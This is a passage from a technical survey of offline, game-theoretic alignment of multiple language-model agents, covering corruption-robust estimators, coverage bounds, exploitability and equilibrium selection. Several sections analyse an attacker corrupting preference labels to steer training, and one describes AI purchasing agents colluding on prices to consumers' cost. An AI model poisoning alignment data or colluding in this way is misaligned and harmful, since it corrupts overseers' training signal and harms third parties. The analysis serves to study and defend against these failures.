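Suppose a tenth of the comparisons in the negotiation log are between IC and CC, and the rest are split equally between CC versus CI and CI versus II. Honest annotators for user 1 prefer IC to CC 57 per cent of the time. An attacker who can alter 1 per cent of the log can change a tenth of the labels for this pair, reducing the share that favour IC to 47 per cent. The estimated reward difference then falls from 0.3 to −0.1. In the estimated game, conceding is now better for assistant 1 whatever assistant 2 does, so the only equilibrium is CI, where user 1 gets 0.2 and user 2 gets 0.9.

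CI is also an equilibrium of the true game, so its exploitability gap is zero. A bound on the gap does not protect against an attacker who only wants to choose among equilibria.

Other attacks do create a gap, and a longer log doesn't remove it. Suppose one player has two responses, and a tenth of the log again compares them. The first response is better by 0.4 in one game, and the second is better by 0.4 in another. Honest annotators pick the better response about 60 per cent of the time. By corrupting 1 per cent of the labels in the log, the attacker can bring that down to 50 per cent in either game, so the learner can't tell the games apart however long the log is. Any policy it chooses loses at least 0.2 in one of them.

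*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version for a single learner and logged rewards. The attacker can concentrate the corruption on a part of the log that makes up at most 1/d of it, so no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of dHε, even with unlimited data.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Nika and colleagues first estimate each player's reward weights $\theta_i$. Let $x_k$ be the difference between the features of the two trajectories in record k. The trimmed estimator, which comes from *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022), chooses the weights together with the set S of records to keep:

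$$\max_{\theta_i}\ \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)n}\ \sum_{k\in S}\log\sigma\big(y_{k,i}\langle\theta_i,x_k\rangle\big).$$

Solving this exactly is hard, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the (1 − ε)n records that are most likely under the current weights and refitting the weights to those records. It stops when the likelihood barely improves. Before it starts alternating, it filters out records with outlying feature differences, because the attacker may have altered trajectories as well as labels.

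In the negotiation log, the least likely labels are honest ones that prefer CI to CC, so trimming discards some of those and keeps the attacker's false labels.

### The bound with uniform coverage

If the log covers every direction of feature space, the trimmed weights are close to the true ones. For each outcome, the learner takes the highest and lowest reward that any nearby weights allow. It then works backwards from the last step with robust regression, a form of least squares that limits the influence of altered records. This gives pessimistic and optimistic values for every product policy, and the learner returns the policy with the smallest estimated gap, as in Cui and Du's method. With high probability,

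$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le\tilde O\left(mH\Big(\frac1{\xi_R}+\frac1{\xi_P}\Big)\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}+\frac{mH^2\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi_P\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\xi_R$ and $\xi_P$ measure how well the log covers rewards and transitions in the least covered direction. More records shrink only the second term.

The exponent 1 − o(1) hides a factor that matters at realistic levels of corruption. According to Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the single-model predecessor, it stands for $\varepsilon\exp(\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)})$. This is much smaller than √ε only when ε is tiny:

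| Share altered, ε | $\varepsilon\exp(\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)})$ | √ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.086 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.0021 | 0.01 |

The full theorem for games has a larger factor, $\exp(H+\sqrt{\ln(m/2\delta\varepsilon)})$. This factor is about 43 for one step (H = 1), two players (m = 2), ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, and it grows exponentially with H.

### Unilateral coverage and the worst-case reward

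When the log covers only a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$ and the one-player deviations from it, the estimated weights may be far off in directions that the log misses. The learner therefore keeps a confidence set, which contains all weights whose average log-likelihood is within about

$$6\varepsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{n}\ln\frac{Hn}{\delta}$$

of the trimmed fit. On honest data, every member of this set predicts label probabilities with an average squared error of order ε + 1/n, leaving out other factors. The gap depends on the square root of that error, which produces the √ε in the bound.

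The learner next looks for the weights in the set that give $\pi^*$ the largest gap. With linear rewards, the gradient of a player's gap is the difference in average features between its best deviation and $\pi^*$. The learner knows neither policy, so it substitutes the difference in average features between the two policies that generated the trajectories in each record. It computes these averages with a robust mean, again to limit the attacker's influence. This substitute doesn't depend on the current weights, so all $T_{\mathrm{grad}}$ gradient ascent steps use the same direction. If one policy generated both trajectories, the substitute is close to zero and the weights barely move.

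The learner again computes pessimistic and optimistic values by robust regression, using the chosen weights. It now adds a margin of order $\sqrt\varepsilon+1/\sqrt n$, which is larger where data are sparse, and searches for the product policy with the smallest estimated gap.

The published proof is incomplete here because it bounds the returned policy's true gap with a lemma that applies only to a policy computed from the true rewards, but the algorithm computes its policy from the chosen weights. In the one-round game, adding a margin for uncertainty about rewards would fix the proof. The estimated gap would then be an upper bound on the true gap for every policy, the rate would still be √ε, and the gradient ascent would no longer be necessary.

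### From a Nash equilibrium to a CCE

The last algorithm aims for a CCE, which avoids the search over all product policies. It runs T rounds of Optimistic Hedge at each step of the game, working backwards as described earlier. (The printed pseudocode leaves out the forecast and computes each player's losses only once. The regret theorem needs the forecast, and needs losses that follow the other players' current policies.) The stated bound is

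$$\tilde O\left(m\Big(\frac1{\sqrt{C_R}}+\frac1{\sqrt{C_P}}\Big)\Big(H^{5/2}d^{3/4}\sqrt\varepsilon+\frac{H^2\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\sqrt n}\Big)+\frac{mH^2}{\sqrt{T_{\mathrm{grad}}}}+\frac{m^2H}{T}\right).$$

The constants $C_R$ and $C_P$ measure unilateral coverage of rewards and transitions, and are larger when coverage is better. The bound for a Nash equilibrium is the same except that it lacks the last term.

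| Part of the bound | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| √ε | altered records | a smaller altered share |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | sampling noise | more records |
| $1/\sqrt{T_{\mathrm{grad}}}$ | unfinished gradient ascent | more gradient steps |
| $1/T$ | unfinished equilibrium computation | more rounds of Hedge |

In the theorem statements, $1/\sqrt{T_{\mathrm{grad}}}$ multiplies the data errors, but in the proof it is a separate term, as shown here. The notation also omits the earlier factor that converts errors in label probabilities into errors in reward. That factor reaches about 22,000 for ten steps if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The running time includes a term of order $(md)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is why Nika and colleagues call it quasi-polynomial.

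A small game constructed here shows that unilateral coverage isn't enough for this algorithm. Two players each choose A or B, and player 1's choice comes first.

| Outcome | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| BA | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| AB | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| BB | 0 | 1 | No |

AA is a Nash equilibrium, and the log covers every one-player deviation from it. Suppose the log is unaltered and long enough to make the estimates for logged outcomes exact. Hedge chooses responses by their pessimistic payoffs, which are 0 for BB. Player 1 is then indifferent and keeps its even starting policy, while player 2 moves to A. They end up with an equal mix of AA and BA, which gives player 2 an average of 0.3. Player 2 would earn 0.7 by always playing B, so the gap is 0.4, although the stated bound goes to zero.

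The proof assumes that Hedge finds a policy with nearly the smallest estimated gap, but low regret doesn't ensure that. Uniform coverage removes the problem because it makes the estimates accurate for every outcome that Hedge might play. An efficient algorithm that needs only unilateral coverage would have to steer play towards outcomes the log covers well.

### Corruption with a KL penalty

In the one-round game, a KL penalty provides that steering. The following calculation is new and combines the attacker with the earlier bound based on coverage of the reference policies, $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, one label changes the difference in log-likelihood between two candidate reward functions by at most 1. Replacing a share ε of the records therefore shifts the average difference by at most 2ε. For ordinary maximum likelihood on an unlimited log, this keeps the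 average squared reward error below about 13ε, after removing the shift that the labels leave open. Once GAMD has converged, a player can gain at most about

$$2\sqrt{13\,e^{\eta m}\,C_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\varepsilon}$$

in the regularised game. The dependence on ε is the same as in Nika and colleagues' bound, and the calculation needs no trimming.

Neither bound is very informative when 1 per cent of the records are false. For two players with η = 1 and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}=1$, the KL bound is 1.96, more than any possible gain in reward. It would fall to 0.1 only if fewer than one record in about 38,000 were altered. In Nika and colleagues' bound, √ε is 0.1. With hidden constants set to 1, the factors for two players and the negotiation's four outcomes raise this to 0.57 before the coverage constants are included. That already exceeds the gap of 0.4 when both assistants always insist. A game with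 five steps multiplies the figure by another 56.

### Whether √ε is necessary

Nika and colleagues leave open whether √ε is the best possible rate under unilateral coverage, since the known lower bounds are only linear in ε. A linear rate is possible for a small one-round game with logged rewards. Altering a share ε of the records shifts the average reward of an outcome a by at most about ε/μ(a), where μ(a) is that outcome's share of the log. Suppose there are N outcomes, and neither the equilibrium nor any one-player deviation from it produces an outcome more than C times as often as it appears in the log. Averaged over the outcomes of any of these policies, the shift is then at most about NCε. When N is large, this bound can exceed one of order √ε, so the hard case is a game with many outcomes or features.

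Results on related problems are mixed. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) reports the optimal order in ε for zero-sum games under extra structural assumptions. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a linear rate for a single learner, but it measures corruption by the errors it causes in estimated values, a measure that Nika and colleagues consider undefined for preference data. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) still obtains rates of √ε and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ when the data cover only one good policy.

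The algorithms also need ε, or an upper bound on it, as an input. Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that without full coverage, no method can perform well on both clean and corrupted logs unless it is told which kind it has. Suppose a response appears in a share ε of the log and looks excellent. It may be excellent, or the attacker may have altered all of those records. The log is the same in both cases, so a learner that chooses the response in the first will also choose it in the second.

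Nika and colleagues report no experiments and leave implementation to future work. Mandal and colleagues mention only preliminary simulations of the single-model version in a large grid-world, and did not test it on language models.

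## How far the guarantees reach real language models

Chen and Zhang prove their guarantee for policies stored as tables, with a separate probability for every response to every prompt. A language model instead generates each response one token at a time, using weights shared across all prompts. Applying the theorem to real models requires replacing several of its steps with approximations, and some of its assumptions are false for those models.

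### Too many responses to list

In principle, capping the length of responses satisfies the assumption that the set of possible responses is finite. But in each round GAMD computes the expected payoff of every possible response and normalises over all of them, which is infeasible for responses longer than a few tokens.

A practical substitute is to draw N candidate responses from each model and solve the game among the candidates. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, do this for a zero-sum game in which two policies compete to write the response that people prefer. Their Best-of-Nash algorithm samples N responses from a base model, asks a preference model about every pair, and finds a Nash equilibrium by linear programming. A rival might use a response outside the sample, so their proof needs

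$$N \ge 4C\ln(2/\varepsilon),$$

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs from the base model, and C is one divided by the smallest probability that the base model gives any response. With ten equally likely responses and ε = 0.04, that is about 160 draws. For long texts C is astronomically large, and no realistic sample satisfies the condition.

A general-sum game also needs a score for every combination of the players' candidates. With 64 candidates each, two players have 4,096 combinations per prompt and three have 262,144.

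### Updates that a network can only approximate

Training the models avoids the sampling step at run time, but a network can't apply GAMD's update exactly, because changing its answer to one prompt also changes its answers to others. The normalising sum, at least, is easy to avoid. It cancels when the update compares two responses a and b:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_i^{(t+1)}(a)}{\pi_i^{(t+1)}(b)} - \ln\frac{\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} = \eta\,\big[\bar Q_i^{(t)}(a)-\bar Q_i^{(t)}(b)\big],$$

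where $\bar Q_i^{(t)}$ is the average of the expected payoffs over the first t rounds. A developer can sample pairs of responses and train the network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, derive a loss of this kind from a related update.

GAMD's regret bound holds whatever the other players do, so the effect of an imperfect fit can also be bounded. If the network's policy earns on average δ less per round than the exact update would have earned against the same opponents, the player's possible gain in the estimated game rises by at most δ. Running more rounds doesn't reduce this part of the error.

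### Reward models that miss the truth

The theorems assume that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right. A neural reward model is very unlikely to meet this condition, and when it doesn't, more data only brings the fit closer to the best candidate. Suppose a root-mean-square error of 0.1 remains on outcomes sampled from the reference models. With two players and η = 1, the earlier bound based on coverage of the reference policies still allows each player a gain of $2\sqrt{7.39\times 0.01}$, or about 0.54, however much data is collected.

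Hosseini and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in their game. With ten equally likely responses, for example, a preference model might predict that response 1 beats each of the others 64 per cent of the time and that the others are tied. In one possible world, response 1 really is the best, while in another, response 2 beats it 64 per cent of the time. The model's error is only 0.04 in both worlds, because only one pair is wrong, and the learner cannot tell from the model's output which world is real. Whatever policy the learner chooses, a rival beats it at least 57 per cent of the time in one of the worlds.

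In practice the errors are also unlikely to fall on harmless responses, because optimisation can favour the responses that the reward model overvalues, as *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out. Collecting fresh labels on the trained models' responses solves this, but the learning is then no longer offline. With a fixed log, a developer can only hold back some records and check the reward model on those.

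### Conversations instead of single moves

In Chen and Zhang's game, the models each answer once, at the same time. Real negotiating assistants exchange messages, and each may have private instructions from its user. Nika and colleagues allow several steps, but every player sees the same state. Chen and Zhang leave both longer games and hidden information to future work.

A developer can keep the one-shot theorem by treating a whole negotiating strategy as a single response. For example, they could prepare five versions of each assistant, log complete conversations for all 25 pairings, and ask annotators to compare the final agreements. Each player then has only five responses, so GAMD can list them all and update exactly. But the equilibrium only rules out gains from switching to another of the five versions.

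*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) builds such a list automatically. Its method solves the game restricted to the strategies found so far, trains a new strategy to do well against that solution, adds it to the list and repeats. Because the setting is offline, the method trains new strategies against neural networks fitted to logged games, which predict how the game continues. Nguyen and Wellman tested it on a general-sum bargaining game in which two players with private valuations divide a pool of items within ten turns. The strategies were small networks that choose among numerical offers, not language models.

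### A known reference policy for every player

GAMD requires the probabilities that each reference policy assigns to its responses. A developer can compute these for an open-weight model by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens, but many commercial models return only text. The method of sampled candidates works without these probabilities because it can start with equal weight on each of the N samples.

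A harder problem arises when different firms own the models. A rival firm that retrains its negotiator is not subject to the KL penalty, so the relevant gap for that firm is the one without the penalty.

Many training pipelines also update the reference model during training. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, a method for the two-player game in which policies compete to write the preferred response. The practical version of this method uses the model from each iteration as the reference for the next. If one regularised update can make a response $e^\eta$ times as likely, three can make it $e^{3\eta}$ times as likely. For two players with η = 1, the factor $e^{\eta m}$ in the data requirement then rises from 7.4 to about 400. Direct Nash Optimization handles this growth by sampling and rating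 new responses in every iteration, which a learner with a fixed dataset cannot do.

### Keeping the policies from every round

GAMD outputs a mixture of the policies from all T rounds. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing the 260 rounds calculated earlier for two players would require about four terabytes per player. Developers could reduce this by storing each round as a small set of changes to one shared model. If they run GAMD on sampled candidates instead, each round's policy is just a list of N weights.

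Most implementations keep only one model. In theory, Direct Nash Optimization returns a mixture of all iterations, but the practical version returns a single selected checkpoint. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical version does not inherit the guarantees, and their reasons also include finite samples, ratings by a language model and the filtering of training pairs. Losing the mixture is more serious for a CCE, because separate checkpoints can't reproduce a correlated policy. A single checkpoint per player is safe only if play converges on its own, as it does under a strong enough KL penalty.

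### Experiments with language models

A brief search found no experiment that computes a CCE between language models from logged preferences. The closest experiments use other kinds of game or other data. They include the work of Wu and colleagues and of Hosseini and colleagues, as well as *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Game | Preference data | Equilibrium sought |
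|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, one shared judge | Constant-sum | New responses in each iteration | Nash |
| Wu and colleagues, several reward models | General-sum | New responses in each iteration | Nash, without a guarantee |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Constant-sum | Fixed preference model, new responses at run time | Nash |
| Hahn and colleagues | General-sum in effect | Models answer and judge during training | Stackelberg |

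Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three iterations. In each one, the current model answered new prompts, a reward model chose between the answers, and the training loss compared the current model with a weighted mix of its earlier versions, which served as the opponents. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the trained model scored 57.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, compared with 50.2 for the starting model and 56.1 for the best earlier method. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the trained model scored 52.3, the starting model 45.0 and the best earlier method 48.0.

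Having more players may not have caused the improvement. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, consider a game in which each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others. If all the others use the two-player Nash policy, no alternative beats them more than half the time, so that policy is also an equilibrium of the larger game. They add that training against different opponents breaks the symmetry and no longer solves the original game.

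In their general-sum version, Wu and colleagues gave each player its own reward model. The three resulting models scored between 56.0 and 59.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and between 50.3 and 51.2 on Arena-Hard. However, this game has little strategic content because each reward model gives every response a single score, and the response with the highest score has the best chance of winning whatever the others write. Without the KL penalty, each player could ignore its opponents and maximise its own score. Doing so would hurt either assistant in the negotiation.

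Hosseini and colleagues come closest to offline learning, because they train no policy and collect no new human labels. They drew 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a fixed preference model to compute the equilibrium. Another language model then compared the chosen responses with reference answers on 100 prompts from each dataset, and a draw counted as half a win.

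| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with repeated play. With 100 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The differences between the two algorithms are well within this sampling error, but the gains over the base model on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback exceed it.

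Hahn and colleagues worked with three pools of nine, eight and four different models. A leader algorithm picks an instruction, two models answer it, and the remaining models score the answers, with more weight given to judges with a good record. The models then train on the results. After eight rounds of 64 duels, the best version averaged 0.563, 0.544 and 0.609 over twelve benchmarks in the three pools, respectively. The previous method, which picks instructions at random, averaged 0.524, 0.533 and 0.579.

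The leader earns reward for finding difficult instructions on which the answers differ usefully in quality, while the models train to give better-rated answers. Their payoffs need not sum to a constant, so the game is in effect general-sum. The target is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a choice and the others respond to it. Hahn and colleagues approximate it by updating the leader and the models in turn. Average play approaches a CCE only if every player has low regret. The leader uses a low-regret algorithm, but the models' training steps do not guarantee low regret.

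The main results of all these experiments are benchmark scores or win rates against fixed answers. These can rise without the policy getting closer to an equilibrium. Tsai and colleagues raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent, but GPT-4o was also the teacher and the judge. They also cite work in which a program reached 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 by returning the same adversarially written text for every prompt.

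### Measuring the gap by training a deviator

A developer can test a joint policy directly by freezing it and training one player to earn more reward by deviating from it. In each training episode, the coordinator draws a prompt and a round number, and the other models respond with their policies for that round. The deviating model sees only the prompt, as the CCE condition requires. After training, the developer estimates how much the player can gain by comparing its reward on new prompts with the reward it would get there from following the joint policy. The developer repeats this for every player.

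The result is a lower estimate of the gain from deviating, because training may miss the best deviation. In the negotiation, for example, an assistant can gain 0.033 by always insisting instead of following the policy that plays IC, CI and CC a third of the time each. If training settled on always conceding, the deviator would lose 0.1, and the policy would wrongly appear safe from deviation.

Nguyen and Wellman reduced this risk by trying many deviations. They trained new strategies in the true game against each solution from the last 20 of 40 iterations, added all the strategies learned offline, and simulated 1,000 games for every combination. They estimated the gain from the best strategy in this collection, but a better one may still exist outside it.

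A developer can estimate the regularised gap by sampling instead of training. The value of the best deviation is $\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta u_i(a_i)}\big]$, where $u_i(a_i)$ is the expected payoff of response $a_i$ and the expectation is over responses from the reference model. The developer can therefore sample responses from that model, score them against the frozen opponents and average $e^{\eta u_i(a_i)}$ to estimate the expectation. By a standard concentration bound, estimating the value for one prompt to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,200 responses at η = 1 and about 640,000 at η = 5, however many possible responses there are. Scoring each response against k random draws of the opponents' responses, instead of computing $u_i$ exactly, raises the estimate by at most η/(8k) on average.

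Both tests need scores from people or from another source that the learner didn't use. If the learner's own fitted reward model supplies the scores, the tests measure the gap in the estimated game, which the algorithm has already made small.

### What a log can verify

Without new play or labels, the developer has to estimate the gap from the log. The simplest method inserts the fitted payoffs into the formula for the gap, so errors in the payoffs directly affect the estimate. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) show how to reduce the effect of these errors in a two-player zero-sum game where each player chooses which language model should answer a prompt. They seek a Nash equilibrium, using a log that compares only some of the models on each prompt.

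For one pair of models and one prompt, let g be the true average margin of preference and $\hat g$ the fitted one. Let S be 1 if the log contains the comparison and 0 otherwise, and let Z be its outcome. If $\hat e$ is the estimated probability that the log contains it, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat g + \frac{S}{\hat e}\,(Z-\hat g).$$

When the choice of comparisons depends only on the prompt, this averages to $g + (1-e/\hat e)(\hat g-g)$, where $e$ is the true logging probability and $\hat e$ is its estimate. The bias is now the error in the fitted margin multiplied by the relative error in the logging probability. If the fitted margin is off by 0.2 and the estimated logging probability is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the remaining bias is about 0.018. Ma and colleagues also design a training loss that keeps this property when a network learns the equilibrium for each prompt.

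The RouterBench test used ten language models, 8,742 prompts, and preferences sampled from three judges. The learned policy had an exploitability of 0.380, compared with 0.398 without the correction. On a driving task, exploitability was 0.066 with the correction and 0.068 without it. These improvements are small, and the best opponent on RouterBench could still win by 38 percentage points, so payoff error was evidently not the main obstacle there.

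The correction could also help in a general-sum game, though Ma and colleagues don't cover that case. If the log contains ratings of outcomes sampled from known reference policies, the learner can estimate a joint policy's value by taking the reward model's prediction and adding the average of its weighted errors on held-out records. Each error's weight is the outcome's probability under the joint policy divided by its probability under the reference policies. This estimate is unbiased even if no candidate reward function is correct. For GAMD's policies, the weights never exceed $e^{\eta m}$. With two players, η = 1, a rating noise of 1 and 10,000 held-out records, the standard error from that noise is at most about 0.03. With ten players it could be as large as 1.5, which would make the estimate useless. The same calculation can test a particular deviation if the learner chose it without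 looking at the held-out records and it stays close to the reference policy.

No correction helps with comparisons that are missing from the log. For these, S is always 0 and the formula returns the original prediction. In the negotiation, if the log lacks II, the gap of IC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, because assistant 2 might earn as much as 1 by insisting, instead of 0.2.

Nguyen and Wellman argue that no realistic log of a large game covers a policy and all the deviations from it. They therefore don't try to verify an equilibrium offline, and instead look for the candidate most likely to have a small equilibrium gap. Their method trains four networks to predict payoffs and penalises strategies on which the networks disagree. It also favours strategies that leave little uncertainty about what opponents could gain by deviating.

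With 500 logged games between equilibrium strategies, the players' combined gain from deviating averaged 1.96, and with 2,000 games it fell to 0.64. With logs of random play, the corresponding gains were 3.98 and 1.40. The penalties that made the payoff predictions most accurate did not produce the smallest gains, because too much caution kept the search away from valuable strategies. Nguyen and Wellman could see this only because they could test in the true game.

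## What a small exploitability gap says about alignment

A small exploitability gap means that no model, judged by its own learned payoff, could gain much by committing to another policy while the others keep theirs. This matters for alignment because developers rarely stop training. Suppose they train both negotiating assistants always to concede, which gives each user 0.6. Either assistant could gain 0.3 by always insisting. A firm that keeps training its assistant on its own users' ratings will then reward insisting, and a firm that releases the best-rated of ten versions will select for it. If both firms do this, the talks collapse, which neither firm wanted. Under the coin flip between IC and CI, further training or selection of one assistant would not favor such a switch, because always insisting or always conceding would lower its payoff.

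A zero gap doesn't guarantee that play returns to the equilibrium after a disturbance. At the negotiation's symmetric Nash equilibrium, if further training makes assistant 1 insist slightly more often, conceding becomes the better response for assistant 2, and training then moves the pair to IC.

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a small gap "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". The claim is about the constant-sum game in which rival policies compete to write the response people prefer. Ignoring the KL penalty, a gap of 0.02 in that game means no rival wins more than 51 per cent of comparisons. In a general-sum game the same gap supports a much weaker conclusion, because equilibria with equal gaps can give a user very different payoffs. IC, CI and the symmetric Nash equilibrium of the negotiation all have a gap of zero,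 but user 1 gets 0.9, 0.2 and 0.36 respectively.

### Harm to people outside the game

*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) describes two purchasing agents that work for different organisations and drift into splitting prices between them. Both organisations benefit and consumers pay more. The consumers' losses appear in neither agent's payoff, so they don't affect the exploitability gap. Similarly, suppose that in the negotiation, any deal where exactly one assistant insists lowers a third party's payoff by 2. The coin flip would still have the same gap.

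A developer can penalize the assistants for the harm, but the effect depends on how the penalty is assigned. If both assistants lose 0.35 whenever exactly one of them insists, mutual concession becomes an equilibrium, because insisting against an opponent that concedes now yields 0.55 instead of 0.9. Collapse also becomes an equilibrium, because conceding to an opponent that insists now yields −0.15. If only the assistant that insists loses 0.35, conceding is better whatever the other does, and CC is the only CCE. A penalty that depended only on the other assistant's response would not change the equilibria, because it would cancel from the equilibrium conditions.

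The developer also needs data on the harm to set the charge. A preference log with one label per user doesn't contain that data, so the developer would have to ask the people affected.

### Equilibria with low total payoffs

GAMD, Chen and Zhang's iterative algorithm, settled on 0.39 for each assistant in the earlier example, although another CCE gave each 0.55. In some games every CCE is poor. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, use this version of the prisoner's dilemma:

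| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, so mutual defection is the only CCE, with a total payoff of 0.4. If a coordinator instead flips a coin to decide which player cooperates while the other defects, the total rises to 1.0. Each player then averages 0.5 and could get 0.6 by always defecting, so neither can gain more than 0.1 by deviating alone.

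Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar call the highest total available at each level of tolerated gain the exploitability welfare frontier, and prove that it is always concave for CCEs. In this game, tolerating a gain of 0.1 per player adds 0.6 to the total. Tolerating another 0.3 is enough to permit full cooperation but adds only 0.2. A developer who insists on a gap of zero here gives up most of the available benefit. But each player still has a reason to leave the better policy, so keeping them to it requires something like a contract or a limit on retraining.

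### Deviations by groups

The exploitability gap measures only what models can gain by deviating one at a time, so it can be small even when several models could gain by changing together. A company that runs several of the models can retrain them together, and two firms can agree to change theirs at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two models that move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation each gain 0.4.

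One could require a strong equilibrium, a joint policy from which no group of players can deviate so that all its members gain. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because a player who sometimes cooperates would gain by defecting, and two players who always defect would both gain by cooperating. Coalition-proof equilibrium is a weaker requirement that considers only group deviations that would not themselves break down. Mutual defection meets it, since an agreement to cooperate would not last, but Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar prove that some three-player games lack even a coalition-proof CCE.

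They therefore look for the policy that minimises the largest average gain per member that any group, including a group of one, can get by deviating. Such a policy always exists. In the prisoner's dilemma it is the coin flip, which reduces that gain from 0.4 to 0.1. In the negotiation it is the even mix of IC, CI and CC, which failed the CCE test earlier. One assistant can gain 0.033 by leaving it, and the pair can gain an average of 0.033 per member by switching to CC.

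When the game is small enough to write out, a linear program finds this policy. For many-player games with a compact description, the problem is NP-hard, and the running time of Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar's algorithm grows exponentially with a measure of how densely the players affect one another. They prove that no method can do much better if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That hypothesis is false because it implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT have refuted, so a faster method may exist. The NP-hardness result does not depend on either hypothesis.

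Abandoning CCEs altogether may be unnecessary. In randomly generated games, the CCE least vulnerable to groups of players did almost as well as the best policy of any kind. Four standard learning algorithms did much worse, and in a second set of random games they became more vulnerable to pairs of players as the games got larger. Most of the difference came from the choice of CCE.

When language models form teams, too, the more stable teams can have a lower total payoff. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), mixed-model teams had a welfare score of 0.81, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for single-model teams, but they were less stable than the all-GPT-4 and all-Claude teams.

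### Deviations after seeing the recommendation

A CCE only rules out gains from commitments made in advance. A deployed model reads its recommendation before it answers, so further training can teach it to follow some recommendations and ignore others.

This weakness is why a CCE can consist entirely of strictly dominated responses. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives an example that is easily adapted to two models that must write matching documents. Each chooses format A or B and writes either a sound version or a flawed one. A model scores 1 if the formats match and 0 if they don't, minus 0.4 if its own version is flawed. A coordinator flips a coin for the format and tells both models to write the flawed version, so each scores 0.6. A model that opts out and always writes a sound A matches only half the time and scores 0.5 on average, so the policy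 is a CCE. But a model told to write a flawed A could write a sound A instead and score 1.

An exact correlated equilibrium uses only rationalizable responses, which are those left after repeatedly deleting dominated responses, including any that become dominated along the way. According to Wang and colleagues, an approximate correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of deleted responses in some games, unless the permitted error is exponentially small in the number of responses.

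Their own algorithms first find one rationalizable outcome. Starting from any outcome, each player repeatedly switches to its best response to what the others did in the previous round, and each pass survives one more round of deletion. The algorithms then learn an equilibrium from there. With m players, A responses each, L rounds of deletion, an equilibrium error of ε and a dominance margin of Δ, the numbers of trials are of order

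$$\frac{LmA}{\Delta^2}+\frac{mA}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ for a CCE},\qquad \frac{LmA}{\Delta^2}+\frac{mA^2}{\min\{\epsilon^2,\Delta^2\}}\ \text{ for a correlated equilibrium.}$$

For three players with 100 responses each, L = 2 and both tolerances at 0.1, finding a CCE takes about 90,000 trials and finding a correlated equilibrium takes about 3.1 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of trials needed to identify every rationalizable response grows exponentially with the number of players.

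These figures apply to a learner that can try any response and observe a noisy payoff. Learning from a fixed log of a one-round game places weaker demands on the data. If a player switches to response b only after certain recommendations, it plays b against any combination of the others' responses at most as often as if it had committed to b from the start. A log that covers every one-player commitment therefore covers these deviations too, with the same constant. The added difficulty is mostly computational, because low external regret no longer suffices. This observation applies to the game without the KL penalty, and Chen and Zhang leave correlated equilibrium in the regularised game to future work.

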